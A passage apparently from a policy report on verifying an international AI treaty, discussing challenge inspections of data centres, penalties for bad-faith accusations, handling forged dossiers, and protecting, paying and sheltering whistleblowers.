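A state might request an inspection to learn how a rival's data centre works. Under the chemical convention, the inspected state may protect sensitive installations and information unrelated to the treaty, and may propose other ways to demonstrate compliance. The test-ban treaty requires inspectors to start with the least intrusive procedures where possible. In the draft AI treaty, both the accuser and the accused must approve the inspectors, who may pass on only what is relevant to the agreement. That protects secrets, but a violator could delay an inspection by rejecting one inspector after another. The parties should agree on a list of inspectors before any allegation arises.

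Interviews carry the same risk, because a verifier could press an engineer for trade secrets under the pretext of checking a leak. Baker and colleagues suggest agreeing in advance on what the verifier may ask or tell employees, so that the employer can find out if interviewers exceed those limits.

Penalties could deter accusations made in bad faith. Making the accuser pay for the inspection, as the chemical convention allows, is a weak deterrent if the inspection reveals a rival's secrets. Losing the right to request inspections, one of the test-ban treaty's penalties, is a stronger one. Nobody had ever used the chemical convention's challenge inspection when Scher wrote about it in 2026, so there is little experience to go on.

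An inspection that finds nothing does not show that the accuser acted in bad faith. If the verifier inspects whenever the probability of a violation is at least 9%, then of 20 inspections at that threshold, about 18 will find nothing even if every accuser is honest. A state that feared punishment after every such inspection would stop reporting real suspicions. The penalty should therefore apply only if the accuser knew that the evidence was false or deliberately hid its origin.

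No such penalty can apply to a forger who writes to an anonymous mailbox, because no state has requested anything. A government that hands over a dossier is easier to hold responsible. The treaty could require it to keep the original files and to explain how it got them and what tests it ran, as the IAEA asked its member state to do. A government that refuses may have a source to protect, so the verifier can still look into the allegation, but the verifier should count the dossier as content alone, the weakest category in the table.

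### Honest sources

An employee who risks prison to send one genuine file may feel abandoned if the verifier answers only with a records request, and the request may alert the violator. But accepting single files as proof would not help honest employees for long, because governments would stop believing any such files after a few successful forgeries. A low threshold for the first step gives the employee's report a real chance of having an effect, if the verifier acts before the evidence disappears. If the leaker says that lorries are removing servers, the verifier should skip the request for clarification. The chemical convention permits a challenge inspection without one, and the draft AI treaty lets officials check people and vehicles leaving the site during the 24 hours before access.

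Money can encourage reports, and paying only for independently confirmed allegations makes lying less profitable. Suppose the verifier confirms 30% of true reports and mistakenly confirms 1% of false ones. A reward of €1 million is then worth €300,000 on average to an honest source and €10,000 to a liar. Honest sources can still go unpaid if a violator destroys the evidence that would confirm their reports. Scher and colleagues warn that states may see payments as bribing citizens to defect, so a treaty between rivals might have to do without them.

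Asylum also gives people a reason to invent allegations, but the verifier cannot delay it until an inspection confirms the claim, since the source may be under arrest by then. States should therefore offer protection early and withhold money until after the inspection. A few false claims will succeed as a result, but sheltering a liar does much less harm than sanctioning an innocent country.

Once a source is safe, the verifier can ask about much that the file doesn't contain, such as who sat nearby, what failed during the run, which supplier was late, and who else would know. It can then check the answers against records the source could not have seen. Polygraphs would add little, since, as Scher points out, scientists have not established that they are reliable for screening. A source who stays in place can refuse any question, and the verifier should not hold this against them.

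Baker and colleagues would let the parties define what employees may disclose under protection. Protection would cover a description of the violation and leads for further investigation, but generally not digital copies of models, data or code. This reassures employers and reduces the verifier's dependence on files that anyone could forge. But an employee who has already sent a configuration file could lose protection for supplying the evidence that prompted the inquiry. The treaty should protect that person from retaliation anyway and require the verifier to delete whatever it does not need.

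If an inquiry finds nothing, the verifier should record the allegation as unconfirmed rather than false, and keep the file with an independent time-stamp. If a second employee describes the same cluster two years later, the verifier will then have a record that predates the new report.
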